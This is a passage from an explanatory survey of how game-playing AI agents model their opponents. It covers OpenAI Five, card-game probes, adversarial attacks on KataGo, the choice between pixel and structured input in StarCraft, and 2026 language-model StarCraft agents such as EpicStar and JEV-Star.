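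*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) comes closer to testing whether an agent forecasts its opponent's plans. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight under fog of war to destroy each other's base, and it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. The researchers trained small networks to predict future events from OpenAI Five's memory, including when the enemy would destroy one of its team's buildings.

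The value these networks had to predict was 1 just before the event and was multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each earlier step of 0.133 seconds, so it was about 0.61 a minute before the event and 0.37 two minutes before. The researchers made these predictions for versions of OpenAI Five from different stages of training and tested them on 1,000 self-play games. Predictions of the team's own attacks stopped improving around version 10,000, but predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until training ended at version 56,000.

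OpenAI Five's memory had therefore come to hold more information relevant to enemy attacks. This information did not come from training on the prediction task, because the team stopped the predictions from influencing the main network, as Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. But the small networks that made the predictions had several layers, so they may have computed some of the relevant information themselves, and Raiman and colleagues report no comparison with the same networks reading the raw observations. The enemy in self-play was also a copy of the agent, so information about OpenAI Five's own tendencies would have helped to predict that enemy but might not help against a person.

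### Probes in card games

Card games allow a better comparison, because researchers can calculate what a player could work out from the visible cards alone. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained an agent for Indian Rummy, in which two players draw and discard to build hands of 13 cards. The agent trained against scripted opponents and had no component for predicting an opponent's hand. Mohan then fitted a linear probe to the agent's internal state and compared the probe with card counting, which treats every unseen card as equally likely to be in the opponent's hand.

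The probe had an AUC of 0.744, against 0.710 for card counting. Of the 13 cards each method rated most likely, an average of 6.1 were in the opponent's hand for the probe and 4.8 for card counting. However, card counting as Mohan defines it ignores which cards the opponent has taken from the face-up pile, and those cards are certain to be in their hand until the opponent discards them. The agent's input includes a record of these cards, so some of the probe's advantage may come from that record and not from inference.

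Other agents keep little information of this kind. *SkyNet* (2026), unrelated to the StarCraft bot of the same name, describes a card-playing agent with extra outputs that encourage it to represent hidden information. Linear probes recovered a little information about the hidden cards from this agent, and none from the version without the extra outputs. An agent can therefore learn to play without keeping an estimate of hidden information that a simple probe can find.

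Probing studies can also find beliefs that have little to do with the opponent. For *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on over two million simulated poker hands. A linear probe identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 80 per cent accuracy, and a two-layer probe reached 98 per cent. Another two-layer probe estimated the player's chance of winning, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the calculated values. The researchers did not test whether the model represented the other players' cards.

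### Changing only what the opponent has seen

A probe that finds an estimate of the enemy army is evidence of an opponent model, but theory of mind also requires the agent to represent what the opponent believes. A stricter test would keep the true state of the game fixed, change only what the opponent has seen, and check whether the agent's forecast changes.

Researchers could test whether a StarCraft agent tracks what its opponent knows by starting from a position in which the agent has built an aircraft factory and continuing the game in two ways. In one version an enemy scout sees the factory and escapes, and in the other it turns back just before the factory comes into view. An agent that tracks the opponent's knowledge should expect more anti-aircraft units in the first version.

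The agent might also have learned that opponents whose scouts get deep into its base build more anti-aircraft units, without representing what those scouts saw. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could repeat the test with an unimportant building in place of the factory. Suppose the agent gives a 70 per cent chance of anti-aircraft units when the scout sees the factory, and 25 per cent when the scout turns back before seeing it. If the forecast also rises to 70 per cent when the scout sees the unimportant building, the agent is reacting to the scout's position. If it stays at 25 per cent, the forecast depends on what the scout saw.

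The researchers would also need to know how the opponent's behaviour actually changes. In the Sally-Anne experiment with ToMnet, Rabinowitz and colleagues could check this directly because the observed agents were neural networks too. A StarCraft version could use a trained agent as the opponent and run it with and without the sighting. ROA-Star would be a convenient agent to test because its predictor already forecasts what the opponent will do, so the researchers would not need a probe.

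Nobody appears to have published a Sally-Anne test, which checks for understanding of false beliefs, for an RTS game. *ToM2Vec* (2026) adapted the test to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. An agent watched two players follow a set routine in a kitchen with cupboards, in which one player left and the other came in. After the paper's new training, the agent scored 0.88 over 50 runs, up from 0.74. An existing method also reached 0.88, so most of the ability did not come from the new training. Cooperation is also an easier setting than an RTS match, because a partner has no reason to hide anything or create a false belief.

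### Opponents who study a fixed agent

An agent could pass this test having learned only how opponents behave on average. To adapt, it has to detect that a particular opponent differs from that average and adjust its own play. AlphaStar's anonymous ladder trial did not test for this kind of adaptation.

Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to play as a team, repeatedly, against the same pair of Capture the Flag agents on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours, the testers could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, which the agents kept using, and coordinated their own runs to avoid those routes.

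When the researchers used a new random map for every game, the testers won only 25 per cent of games and drew about 6 per cent. The routes they had learned applied to a single map, and they found no weakness that they could exploit on every map. The same agents played in both tests, so the difference does not show that broader training made them harder to exploit.

OpenAI looked for weaknesses on a larger scale by opening OpenAI Five to the public for four days in April 2019. The system played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 per cent of them. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, and without those games the win rate is 99.0 per cent. Twenty-nine teams beat the system, winning 42 games between them.

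This is good evidence that most people could not find a weakness in four days. But exploitability depends on how well the best opponent does, and an average win rate can hide that. A team that used a reliable winning method in ten games would have lowered the overall win rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The team later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the training system and about a fifth of the computing power. Although OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions, Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five without having trained specifically to beat it. An equilibrium policy would have won at least half of those games on average, so OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 48 percentage points.

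### Beating a program that can see everything

These games all involve hidden information, so a losing agent might have lacked the evidence it needed. That explanation doesn't apply to Go, where both players see the whole board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Like AlphaStar's exploiters, these adversaries had one target and did not need to be good players in general. They won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

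The adversaries won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. KataGo could see every stone, so fog of war did not cause these losses.

KataGo misjudged certain positions and, as a separate failure, kept misjudging them in game after game. A person who lost repeatedly in the same way would usually suspect a trap. A program that judged those positions correctly would not need to adapt, just as an equilibrium player in poker can ignore its opponent's habits.

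A program could reach that suspicion with a simple calculation. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent probability that its opponent has found a method that wins 97 per cent of the time, and assumes that other opponents win 5 per cent of games. One loss raises the probability to 16 per cent, and a second raises it to 79 per cent. Deciding what to do next is harder. Switching to another Go program might not help, because the attack also works on others. In StarCraft, fog may also hide what the opponent did until the program can study the replay.

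### The 2026 series against KataGo

In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo. Shin won the July match in Seoul 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, starting each game with two stones on the board. He resigned the first game after 245 moves on 17 July (이, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, 2026). Two days later he won the second by 4.5 points after nearly five hours (서울신문, *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리*, 2026).

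Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points. 华侨网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), drawing on the Korean agency Yonhap, reports that Shin had five hours plus one 30-second period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and no overall limit. At the start, the handicap gave Shin an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99 per cent chance of winning. That estimate presumably assumes very strong play from both sides, because most observers expected him to lose the match, and KataGo had easily beaten other professionals who received the same handicap.

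If the second game began with the same lead, KataGo gained about 14 points on Shin in that game and 7 in the third. A player who is ahead can give up points for safety, and Shin said before the third game that he would avoid fighting and secure territory. The result is impressive, but it does not show that he could beat KataGo on equal terms.

The series is also weak evidence that Shin won by adapting to KataGo. He won both games after losing the first, but a player with a constant 40 per cent chance of winning each game would win a three-game match about 35 per cent of the time. His cautious plan also made sense for anyone with a large lead. The adversarial attack is much better evidence that opponents can learn to exploit a weakness in a fixed program. Human experts were using it to beat superhuman Go programs years before this match.

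### Whether broader training closes the gaps

One reply is that these programs met too few kinds of opponent in training. An agent that had already learned to counter every workable trick would not need to notice when an opponent was using one. ROA-Star offers some support for this, because training against exploiters that followed chosen human strategies made it harder to beat. Ataraxos also offers some support, because it beat Niemeijer without adapting to him.

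OpenAI also varied the training games, changing the heroes and the items they bought. Berner and colleagues considered this necessary for handling the range of strategies that people use. OpenAI Five's record against the public is consistent with that view, but OpenAI did not run the same test on an agent with less varied training, so we cannot tell how much the variety contributed.

Training against more opponents helps only if they play differently from one another. Mohan tried AlphaStar's method of choosing harder opponents more often, using a pool of two scripted players with almost the same strategy. The agent's win rate rose by 3.4 percentage points against one test opponent and fell by 3.7 against another. Mohan trained each version only once, so these differences could be due to chance. Mohan attributes the result to the pool's lack of the rock-paper-scissors cycles that the method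 is meant to handle.

The strongest evidence against relying on broader training alone comes from the Go program KataGo. Wang and colleagues found that its central weakness remained even in versions trained specifically to resist the attack. This defence should work better in Go than in StarCraft II, because the rules of Go never change and the program can see the whole board. New maps and balance patches in StarCraft II keep creating situations that the agent could not have met against earlier opponents.

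## What raw screen pixels contain and what they leave out

In 2016, DeepMind aimed for its StarCraft agents to eventually play from the picture a human player sees, but AlphaStar received the game as lists and maps of numbers instead. An agent that watched the screen would play on more equal terms with people and could learn from the huge amount of game footage online. It would also understand its opponents better only if the picture contains information about them that the numbers don't.

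### Three ways to receive the game

The research environment Vinyals and colleagues released in 2017 helps in comparing the options, because its designers had to choose what to keep from the ordinary game screen.

The screen shows part of the map in three dimensions from a tilted camera, so units look smaller towards the top and can cover each other up. One high-definition frame, with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and three colour values per pixel, contains about 6.2 million unlabelled numbers. An agent has to learn which patches of colour are soldiers, which are scenery, and which side each soldier is on.

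At release, the 2017 environment offered feature layers instead of this picture, which its developers planned to add later. Feature layers are small grids that each show one property of the map. One layer gives a code for the type of unit in each square, another gives the units' health, and others show who owns the units or which areas are currently visible. One set of layers covers the part of the map on screen, and a coarser set covers the whole map, like the minimap in the corner of a human player's screen. The view is from directly overhead, so every square of a layer covers the same amount of ground. Vinyals and colleagues found that a person could still select and control small units such as Zerglings using layers of 64 by 64 squares. Twenty layers of that size contain about 82,000 numbers, just over 1 per cent as many as the high-definition frame.

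The environment also had a raw interface, which lists every visible unit with its type, owner, position and health. It has no camera, so an agent receives at once everything its units can see. The agent can also order a particular unit without first finding and clicking on it. Vinyals and colleagues considered this "cheating" in comparisons between agents and people.

The first experiments in "StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning" suggest that agents could read the feature layers well enough to recognise and hunt enemies, and were held back more by their inability to learn a long sequence of construction steps. The paper compares trained agents with a novice (a DeepMind game tester) and a Grandmaster on seven short exercises. In one exercise, nine Marines (basic Terran soldiers) fight groups of Roaches, which are Zerg ground units. The best agent averaged 101 points, the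 tester 41 and the Grandmaster 215. In another, where the player moves the camera to find scattered Zerglings, the averages were 49, 46 and 61. But when the task was to build up a base and train Marines, the best agent averaged only 6 points, compared with 138 for the tester and 133 for the Grandmaster.

### AlphaStar's camera

DeepMind (2019) said that AlphaStar viewed the world through a camera. According to the input table that Vinyals and colleagues published with the AlphaStar paper, this camera was a filter on the raw list of units, not an image of the screen. It covered a rectangle of 32 by 20 map units that the agent could move. AlphaStar received full details of ordinary enemy units inside the rectangle. If an enemy unit was outside it but within sight of AlphaStar's own forces, the list gave the unit's owner and position but not its type, which is about as much as a person learns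 from a dot on the minimap.

Some entries in the list gave AlphaStar facts that a person has to infer or remember:

- Attack cooldowns, meaning the time before a unit can fire again. A person estimates these from experience and from watching the unit fire.
- The armour upgrades of visible enemy units.
- Units hidden behind or underneath other units. If eight aircraft hover over the same spot, a person may see what looks like two or three, but the list has eight entries.

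Cooldowns mainly help in a fight, because an agent can pull a unit back just after it has fired. Upgrades and stacked units are more relevant to opponent modelling. Upgrades take money and time, so they are evidence of what the opponent has invested in, and players can stack units to disguise the size of an army. The list also included cloaked enemy units within the camera's view, but without most of their details. On the screen, such a unit is a faint shimmer that people often overlook.

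Vinyals and colleagues tested how the camera affected agents that had only imitated people. These agents won 96 per cent of games against "Elite", one of the game's built-in bots, without the camera and 87 per cent with it. The camera could be a bigger handicap against people, who, unlike the scripted Elite, might try to overload an opponent's attention by attacking in two places at once. TLO noticed this weakness in the version that played on the ladder. When he did several things at once, he said, "it doesn't always catch everything at the same time".

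This experiment compared two versions of a list, so it does not measure how much strength AlphaStar would have lost by playing from raw screen pixels.

### Why the picture cannot hold more about the opponent

To draw a frame, the game takes what the player is allowed to see and turns it into colours. Let H be the hidden state of the opponent's side, F a complete feed of everything the player may see, and P the picture. Lighting, animation and other decoration also affect P, but they do not depend on H. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then states that

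I(H; P) ≤ I(H; F)

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much, on average, learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Redrawing the feed as a picture cannot add information about the opponent and may lose some. This also holds over a whole game if P and F stand for everything the player has received so far.

In the earlier example of the scouted aircraft factory, an agent that reads the scouting result from a list is right about the enemy army 80 per cent of the time. It wins 90 per cent of games when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong, or 78 per cent overall. If a second agent works from the picture and misreads the scouting result one time in ten, either overlooking the factory or mistaking another building for it, it is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of the time and wins 0.74 × 90 + 0.26 × 30 = 74.4 per cent of games. Even with perfect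 vision, it would only match the first agent's 78 per cent.

The argument depends on the feed being complete. The overhead view of the 2017 feature layers left out some ground at the back of the screen that people can see, and the environment did not include the game's sound, only its most important notifications. An agent with the full picture and sound could therefore have information that an agent with the layers lacked. Developers could add the missing information to the feed without switching to pixels.

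A feed can also contain more than the player is supposed to see. In many RTS games, each player's computer runs the whole match but does not display enemy units hidden by the fog of war, so a program that reads the game's memory can still find them. A fair structured interface has to filter these units out.

In *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, Downing (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the online role-playing game on a private server without any images, using the server's network messages and database files containing quest information. It cleared the starting area for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. This is good evidence that a model can play a game designed for human eyes without seeing it, though the files probably contained facts that a player's screen doesn't show.

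The inequality concerns what an agent could work out in principle, not which format is easier to learn from. An agent with a limited training budget might do better with pictures if it starts from a network already trained on images. Such a network may recognise flames or a half-finished wall in a game it was never trained on. But this knowledge comes from the earlier training, and the frame contains no extra information about the opponent. A model trained on a lot of text about a game can apply similar knowledge to a list of units.

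### What is on the screen and what is not

The table shows how much of the work of reading an opponent remains for a player who can see the screen perfectly.

| Question about the opponent | On the screen | What the player has to add |
|---|---|---|
| What are these units? | Their shape, colour and health | Recognition |
| Where is that army going? | Dots moving across the minimap | A few seconds of memory |
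| Are they attacking my second base? | An alert | A look at the base |
| When did they start that building? | How far construction has got | Knowledge of how long it takes |
| What is in the rest of their base? | Nothing | Inference from similar games |
| What are they planning? | At most the first steps | Experience of opponents |
| What do they know about me? | Their scout, while it is in view | An estimate of what the scout saw |

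Timing is some of the most useful information a player can get from the screen. Suppose a scout sees a half-finished factory three minutes into the game. If the factory takes 60 seconds to build, the opponent started it at 2:30 and can use it from 3:30. If the first unit then takes 40 seconds to produce and 30 seconds to cross the map, it cannot arrive before 4:40. The frame contains only the state of the building and the game clock, but an agent can learn the build, production and travel times by playing. AlphaStar's feed had a field for construction progress, whereas an agent using the picture has to judge progress from the building's appearance.

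Better vision does not help with buildings the scout never reached. If the opponent has a Stargate at the back of the base and the scout dies at the front, the pixels are the same as they would be without the Stargate. An agent can only estimate the chance that it exists from past games, as networks that predict unseen units do. The agent also needs to remember what the scout saw, because the picture changes as soon as the scout dies. AlphaStar's recurrent memory could do this from a list of units, and a pixel-based agent would need something similar.

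Working out what the opponent knows takes two steps. Suppose a player loses sight of an enemy scout for ten seconds near a hidden factory. The player has to estimate the probability that the scout went past the factory, say 60 per cent, and the probability that the opponent noticed the factory if it did, say 90 per cent. Together these give a 54 per cent chance that the opponent knows about the factory. Neither probability is in the screen pixels or the list of units, so an agent has to learn to estimate them whichever interface it uses.

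### What recordings of other games could teach

The one large advantage of pixels over a structured feed is that people publish footage of almost all games, while only a few games have research interfaces.

With enough footage, a program could learn how players typically react, such as how often a player who loses workers to a raid strikes back, brings the army home or builds more defences. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of video would have to pick up some of these tendencies, since they affect what appears on the screen. What it learned would count as an opponent model, even if nobody designed it as one. But the model would describe the average player and be unreliable for someone as unusual as sOs.

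Footage of one player's screen also gives a biased sample of what opponents do, because it shows the opponent's army only if that player comes across it. Suppose scouts see a certain building in 1,000 recorded games, after which half of the opponents build aircraft and half build ground armies. The ground armies come into view in 90 per cent of their games, but the aircraft in only 60 per cent, because some games end before the aircraft are ready. The footage will show ground armies in 450 games and aircraft in 300. A program that learns from these sightings alone will estimate the chance of aircraft at 40 per cent instead of 50.

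Footage that shows both sides removes this bias. Vinyals and colleagues (2017) note that professionals routinely review every game, including wins, because the fog hid the opponent's units during play. A program could do the same with replays, or with broadcasts in which the camera moves between the two bases.

A program that sees both sides in training can learn the wrong rule. Suppose it imitates a player who builds detectors in most games where the enemy has a Dark Shrine. If the program can see both bases, the simplest rule is to build detectors whenever a Dark Shrine exists. It cannot follow that rule in its own matches, where fog hides the Dark Shrine. The player was responding to a visible sign, such as heavy gas mining, which the program has not learned to look for. To avoid this, developers can give the program one player's view as input and use the other side only to check its predictions.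 Synnaeve and colleagues trained their defogging networks this way. Similarly, only AlphaStar's value function received the opponent's observations during training.

Predicting reactions also requires knowing what each player saw. If a player builds anti-aircraft units soon after the opponent starts a Stargate, a broadcast showing both bases may not reveal whether the player had seen the Stargate or was following a standard build. Synchronized recordings of both players' screens would show whether the Stargate had come into view. Ordinary video also doesn't record which keys the players pressed, so a program that learns to play from it has to infer their commands from changes in the picture.

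StarCraft replays avoid these problems because researchers can re-run a match from either side and read every command. Video therefore adds less in StarCraft than in games without a replay archive.

### Agents that play from the screen

Jaderberg and colleagues' Capture the Flag agents were already learning to play from pixels in 2018, and researchers who probed the agents' memory found a good deal of information about the state of the game. More recent agents use the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does, which in principle lets one program play many games.

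In early December 2026, Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla streamed an AI agent, Groktimus, playing Diablo IV, an action game in which players fight monsters in real time. According to henry (2026), in *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！*, a fast network turns the last five seconds of video into mouse movements, clicks and key presses, while a larger Grok model handles planning, including how to develop the character. The agent does not read the game's memory or use an internal interface. Most earlier agents of this kind took a screenshot, considered it and then acted, which is too slow for a game where the character can die in the meantime. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said that Groktimus uses the same technology as the company's self-driving software.

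During the stream, Groktimus controlled a level-41 character on the Hard setting, in a group with three human players. It completed an objective and returned to town to collect the reward. A panel on the stream displayed the agent's key presses and mouse movements, but henry reports that sceptics pointed out this showed only that commands had reached the game, not that the model had produced them. He also reports that some Korean viewers thought a person had briefly taken over.

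If Groktimus did play by itself, the stream is good evidence that an agent can see and act quickly enough for a real-time game. It is weak evidence about opponent modelling, because Diablo's monsters follow scripts and do not hide their plans or study the player. The design would also need more memory for an RTS game, because five seconds of video is enough to dodge an attack but not to recall what a scout saw three minutes ago. The larger model would have to store that information and act on it later.

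Counter-Strike would be a better test, because two teams of people try to surprise each other and usually cannot see what the other is doing. In October 2026, Musk said that an earlier version of the software, Digital Optimus, was good at Counter-Strike and could get about halfway through Diablo's campaign. BriefTea's *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk* notes that Musk shared no video or scores. Without knowing whom the software played and how often it won, we cannot tell whether it anticipated its opponents or just aimed well.

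### The Grok 5 challenge

Musk had already proposed a much harder test on 25 November 2025, when he announced a plan for Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, to play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. Like Dota 2, League of Legends has five players on each side and hides much of the enemy's movement. T1, the 2025 world champions, accepted. According to Sheep Esports (2025), Marc Merrill, who co-founded the game's developer, Riot Games, replied "Let's Discuss :)". Most commentators expected T1 to win, and the retired professional Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng promised to shave his head if he ever lost to Grok.

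Under Musk's conditions, Grok 5 would have to watch the monitor through a camera, with vision no better than 20/20, and its reactions and clicks would be no faster than a person's. These conditions address the main complaints about earlier matches. AlphaStar had faster bursts of precise control when it beat MaNa in 2018. Vinyals and colleagues point out in the AlphaStar paper that OpenAI Five did not limit its perception to a camera view, and its matches used only some of Dota 2's heroes. If Grok 5 won under Musk's conditions, it would be difficult to attribute the result to speed or extra information.

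The exact speed limit would matter, however. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) describes the limit as average human ability, while the outlet's other report describes it as no faster than a human. Professional players react and click faster than most people, so an average limit would put Grok 5 at a disadvantage against T1. A limit set at the fastest human speed could give it an advantage, because it could react that quickly every time.

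Musk also said that Grok 5 would learn the game by reading and experimenting, without a training set specific to League of Legends. That would rule out studying a large collection of League matches to learn how teams usually react. Grok 5 could read about common strategies, but it would have to learn how people respond to its own play mostly by playing against them. This restriction would be hard to enforce strictly, since the general data used to train a large model probably includes a lot of discussion of such a popular game.

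The match does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026. In mid-October, Musk said that Tesla's screen-watching software was still learning League of Legends. henry reports that Musk's companies now plan for an Optimus robot to sit at a computer and compete in games in 2027.

### A Warcraft III agent that never sees the screen

A recent agent for Warcraft III, another of Blizzard's strategy games, does not use pixels. It receives the positions and health of units, and other facts about the game, as numbers. A Reddit user called ToraxXx presented the agent on 18 October 2026. It won 90 per cent of its games against the "insane" built-in opponent, which can see the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that the agent trained on a single desktop computer, without human games or hand-written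 strategies.

The agent learned by playing against itself and against the built-in opponent. The training system kept adjusting the built-in opponent's income so that the agent won about half the time. AlphaStar's league also matched some agents with opponents of about their own level, because an agent learns little from one-sided games.

Voss attributes the low cost mainly to the numerical input, since an agent that processes images needs a different kind of network and much more computing power. Faster simulation also helped, and ToraxXx suggested using coding agents to speed up simulation. By contrast, AlphaStar's training without human data produced an agent weaker than StarCraft II's easiest bot. But the two results come from different games and training methods, so they do not show how much difference the newer approach made.

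The Warcraft III result is also weak evidence of opponent modelling. The built-in opponent can see everything, so the agent never has to work out what the opponent can see and would gain nothing by hiding a building. The agent also trained against the same opponent it faced in the test, which gave it many chances to learn that opponent's habits. Vinyals and colleagues found the scripted opponents in StarCraft II easy to exploit because their strategies are narrow, and the same may be true in Warcraft III.

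A more direct test of what pixels contribute would be to train two copies of such an agent against people, one using numbers and the other using the picture, and then compare how well they predict the enemy's hidden army. If the numerical feed is complete, the copy using the picture could at best match the other with enough training. If it predicted better after the same amount of training, the picture must have made the information easier to learn from, and the advantage should shrink as training continued.

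## Language models that reason about the opponent in words

Researchers had to probe OpenAI Five's memory to find out whether it anticipated enemy attacks. With a language model, they can ask about the enemy's plans in the prompt and read the answer. By 2026, agents built on language models could beat StarCraft II's built-in opponents, and one was fast enough to play without pausing the game. Most of the evidence suggests that these agents improved by managing their own economies and armies better. The clearest gains from modelling an opponent came in much simpler games.

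### From game state to orders

Unlike the screen-watching agents in the previous section, these systems usually start from a structured feed. They repeat four steps:

1. A program turns the feed into text, listing the player's resources, buildings, units and work in progress, along with any visible enemies.
2. The language model summarises the situation and writes a plan.
3. The model picks actions from a fixed list, such as "train Zealot" or "build Stargate".
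4. Scripts carry out the actions, including details such as where a building goes.

*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) includes the full instructions for one such agent, EpicStar. They list 72 actions, including four ways of scouting and single commands to attack or retreat. Before choosing an action, the model has to describe its own position, infer the enemy's likely strategy and suggest how to counter it. For example, if the text it receives lists a dozen Zerglings outside the base two minutes into the game, the model might write that the opponent is rushing, then choose to build cannons.

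A written guess like this is an opponent model. It would involve theory of mind if the language model also reasoned about what the opponent had seen of its base, but the instructions do not include that step. The guess may not affect play, because the language model can write "rush" and then build a Stargate anyway. Researchers could test this by editing the guess and checking whether the chosen actions change, much as they can alter part of a trained network's memory.

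### What delay costs

A language model can take several seconds to answer, so most developers pause the game while it works. With the game paused, the agent in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* took about 2 seconds on average to decide directly, and 11.6 seconds when it simulated and reconsidered its decision. The simulation looked only 5 seconds ahead, so in a running game the moment it predicted would have passed before the agent acted.

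Delay matters more for some predictions than for others. An agent that takes 12 seconds to work out that the opponent is planning an air army can still build the counter, because the aircraft are minutes away, but if it takes the same time to recognise a feint, its army may already be in the wrong place.

One remedy is for the model to set general priorities while a faster system makes the immediate choices. In *LLM Driven RTS Doctrine*, a project for the open-source strategy game OpenRA, the model writes a "doctrine", a set of weights that a program turns into fixed rules. Only these rules control the game. They act without waiting for the model but can respond only to situations they cover.

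### Forecasting the next few seconds

StarWM, the forecasting model in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, takes a text description of the game and a proposed action, and predicts what the description will be five seconds later. Its developers trained it on about 50,000 examples from games between a scripted bot and the built-in AI. A separate language model proposes each action, then keeps or changes it after receiving StarWM's forecast.

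In one example, the agent proposed building a Supply Depot, which raises the limit on army size. StarWM predicted that this would leave only 50 minerals, while the player still had 18 unused places under the existing limit. The agent trained a worker instead.

The researchers tested the agent in Terran-against-Terran games on one map, with 20 games in each condition. Papers use different names for the built-in difficulty levels, so the table identifies the levels by number. Level 7 is the strongest that does not cheat, and levels 8 to 10 have extra vision or resources.

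| Built-in opponent | Wins without StarWM | Wins with StarWM |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 20% | 50% |
| Level 6 | 25% | 40% |
| Level 7 | 20% | 50% |

Twenty games are too few to be sure of the gain at any one level. But across all three, wins rose from 13 to 28 out of 60, which is unlikely to be chance.

StarWM mainly models the player's own side. Its developers measured the distance between predicted and actual positions, with a penalty for units it missed or wrongly added. For the player's own units and buildings, the error was 3.46, compared with 8.37 for a forecast of no change. For visible enemies, the error was 18.09, slightly worse than the 16.13 for a forecast of no change, though StarWM predicted their health slightly better than that forecast did.

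The weak enemy forecasts are unsurprising, because StarWM receives only one observation at a time, which doesn't show whether an army has been advancing or retreating. A version that also received two earlier observations predicted enemy positions slightly better. Training also rewards StarWM only for predicting what the player will see, so the model gains nothing by estimating an army that stays hidden.

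An ablation with a smaller language model, playing against level 7, separates the benefit of forecasts from the benefit of extra thinking time. The model won none of its 20 games when it acted directly, and one when it could reconsider. It won two with forecasts from an untrained model and four with forecasts from StarWM. This is modest evidence that accurate forecasts help, but it doesn't show how much the predictions about the enemy contribute, which could be tested by removing them from the forecast.

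The changes in play suggest that the part about the enemy mattered little. When the larger model revised its actions, the action it added most often was building a Supply Depot, which helps against any opponent. It also destroyed more enemy forces relative to its own losses, but either a larger army or a better choice of fights could explain this.

### Reusing past games

EpicStar takes many of its actions from a memory of 4,592 moments, which Wu and Hu stored from five games that a rule-based bot won. During a match, EpicStar looks up moments from the same point on the game clock, finds the one most like the current situation and repeats the action taken then. If there is no action to repeat, it uses one that the language model has recently proposed. Like AlphaStar's imitation of people, this method can reproduce a sensible response to an opponent without predicting what the opponent will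 do.

Wu and Hu tested EpicStar with OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, which are several generations behind GPT-6 Astra. At level 5, EpicStar did best with GPT-4 Turbo, winning 75 per cent of 20 games. An earlier method, which summarises recent observations before each decision, had won 60 per cent with the same model. Wu and Hu took that figure from the earlier work instead of rerunning the games, so differences in maps and game versions may have affected the comparison. At level 6, EpicStar did best with GPT-4o mini, winning 30 per cent of 40 games.

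Without the language model's proposals, wins at level 6 fell from 12 to 7. That ablation removes the model's advice about its own economy and technology as well as its guess about the enemy. A narrower test would delete only the instruction to infer the enemy's strategy.

The opponents followed five scripted styles, and EpicStar had the most trouble with early or well-timed attacks. At level 6, it won one of eight games against rushes and one of eight against timing attacks, but seven of sixteen against opponents that concentrated on economic growth or aircraft. Poor anticipation of attacks could explain this pattern, but so could weak defence, and EpicStar played very few games against each style.

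### Planning while the game runs

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plays without pausing the game. JEV, a commercial model that selects from a list of options, makes the frequent choices, taking a median of 0.42 seconds for each. GPT-6 Astra occasionally writes a plan covering how many workers and bases to aim for, what to save for and when to attack. Writing a plan takes a median of 27.6 seconds, and JEV keeps following the old one until the new one is ready.

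In the agent's four wins, GPT-6 Astra returned a plan about every 51 seconds. The current plan was therefore usually based on information between 28 and 79 seconds old. That is recent enough to decide when to take a second base, but an attacking army can cross the map in less time. JEV can still respond to enemies it sees, and defensive actions can use resources reserved under the plan.

The agent won one game at level 5, one at level 6 and two at level 7, all as Protoss against Zerg on one map. Four wins are weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that wins half its games would win four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The agent lost its only game at level 8, where the opponent has extra vision. After five minutes of that game, the agent's army was worth 900 resources and the opponent's 1,525, and the agent never attacked. The models cost an average of $3.71 per game, almost all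 of it for GPT-6 Astra.

JEV alone could not beat level 2 within 20 minutes. A new Protoss base requires 400 minerals, and the option to build one was available only when JEV had enough. JEV kept spending its minerals on smaller things and never had more than 335 at a decision, so it never got the option. GPT-6 Astra's plans made the agent save for the base.

This problem had nothing to do with the opponent, and JEV-Star has no separate component for predicting one. GPT-6 Astra may take the enemy into account when it writes a plan, but the experiment doesn't measure how much that helps. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of planning, because the version with planning also had better descriptions of its options, handled orders better, and faced different opponents.

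### How much the built-in AI tests

Wu and Hu roughly equate level 5 with the middle of the Silver league and level 7 with the bottom of Gold, the third-lowest of StarCraft II's seven leagues. Level 7 is the "Elite" bot, which AlphaStar's agents usually beat after imitation learning, before any reinforcement learning. JEV-Star's wins are still impressive because Ma and colleagues did not train either of its models to play StarCraft.

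These results provide little evidence about how well language models can read an adaptive human. The built-in AI follows a scripted style and does not study a player's habits between games, whereas the professionals who played ROA-Star adapted to it. An agent with a sound economy and a well-timed attack may beat all five of the built-in AI's styles without identifying any of them.

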